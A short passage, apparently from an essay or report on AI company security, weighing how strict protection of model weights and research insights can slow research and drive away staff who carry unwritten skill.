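| *AI 2027* | Weights of models that can do AI research | Servers, before such models exist |

Measures that protect insights can damage the work that produces them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their two highest security levels to reshape how a company operates by requiring isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company might therefore protect its weights to level 4 and its insights only to level 2 if it thinks an attacker is more likely to want the weights.

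Such limits also make it harder for staff to pass on unwritten skill. Engineers who are not allowed to discuss a failing run with another team will take longer to learn why it failed. A company loses unwritten skill when its experts resign, even if they take no files, so keeping staff is partly a security measure. Restrictions that make researchers want to leave could supply a rival with the people it needs.
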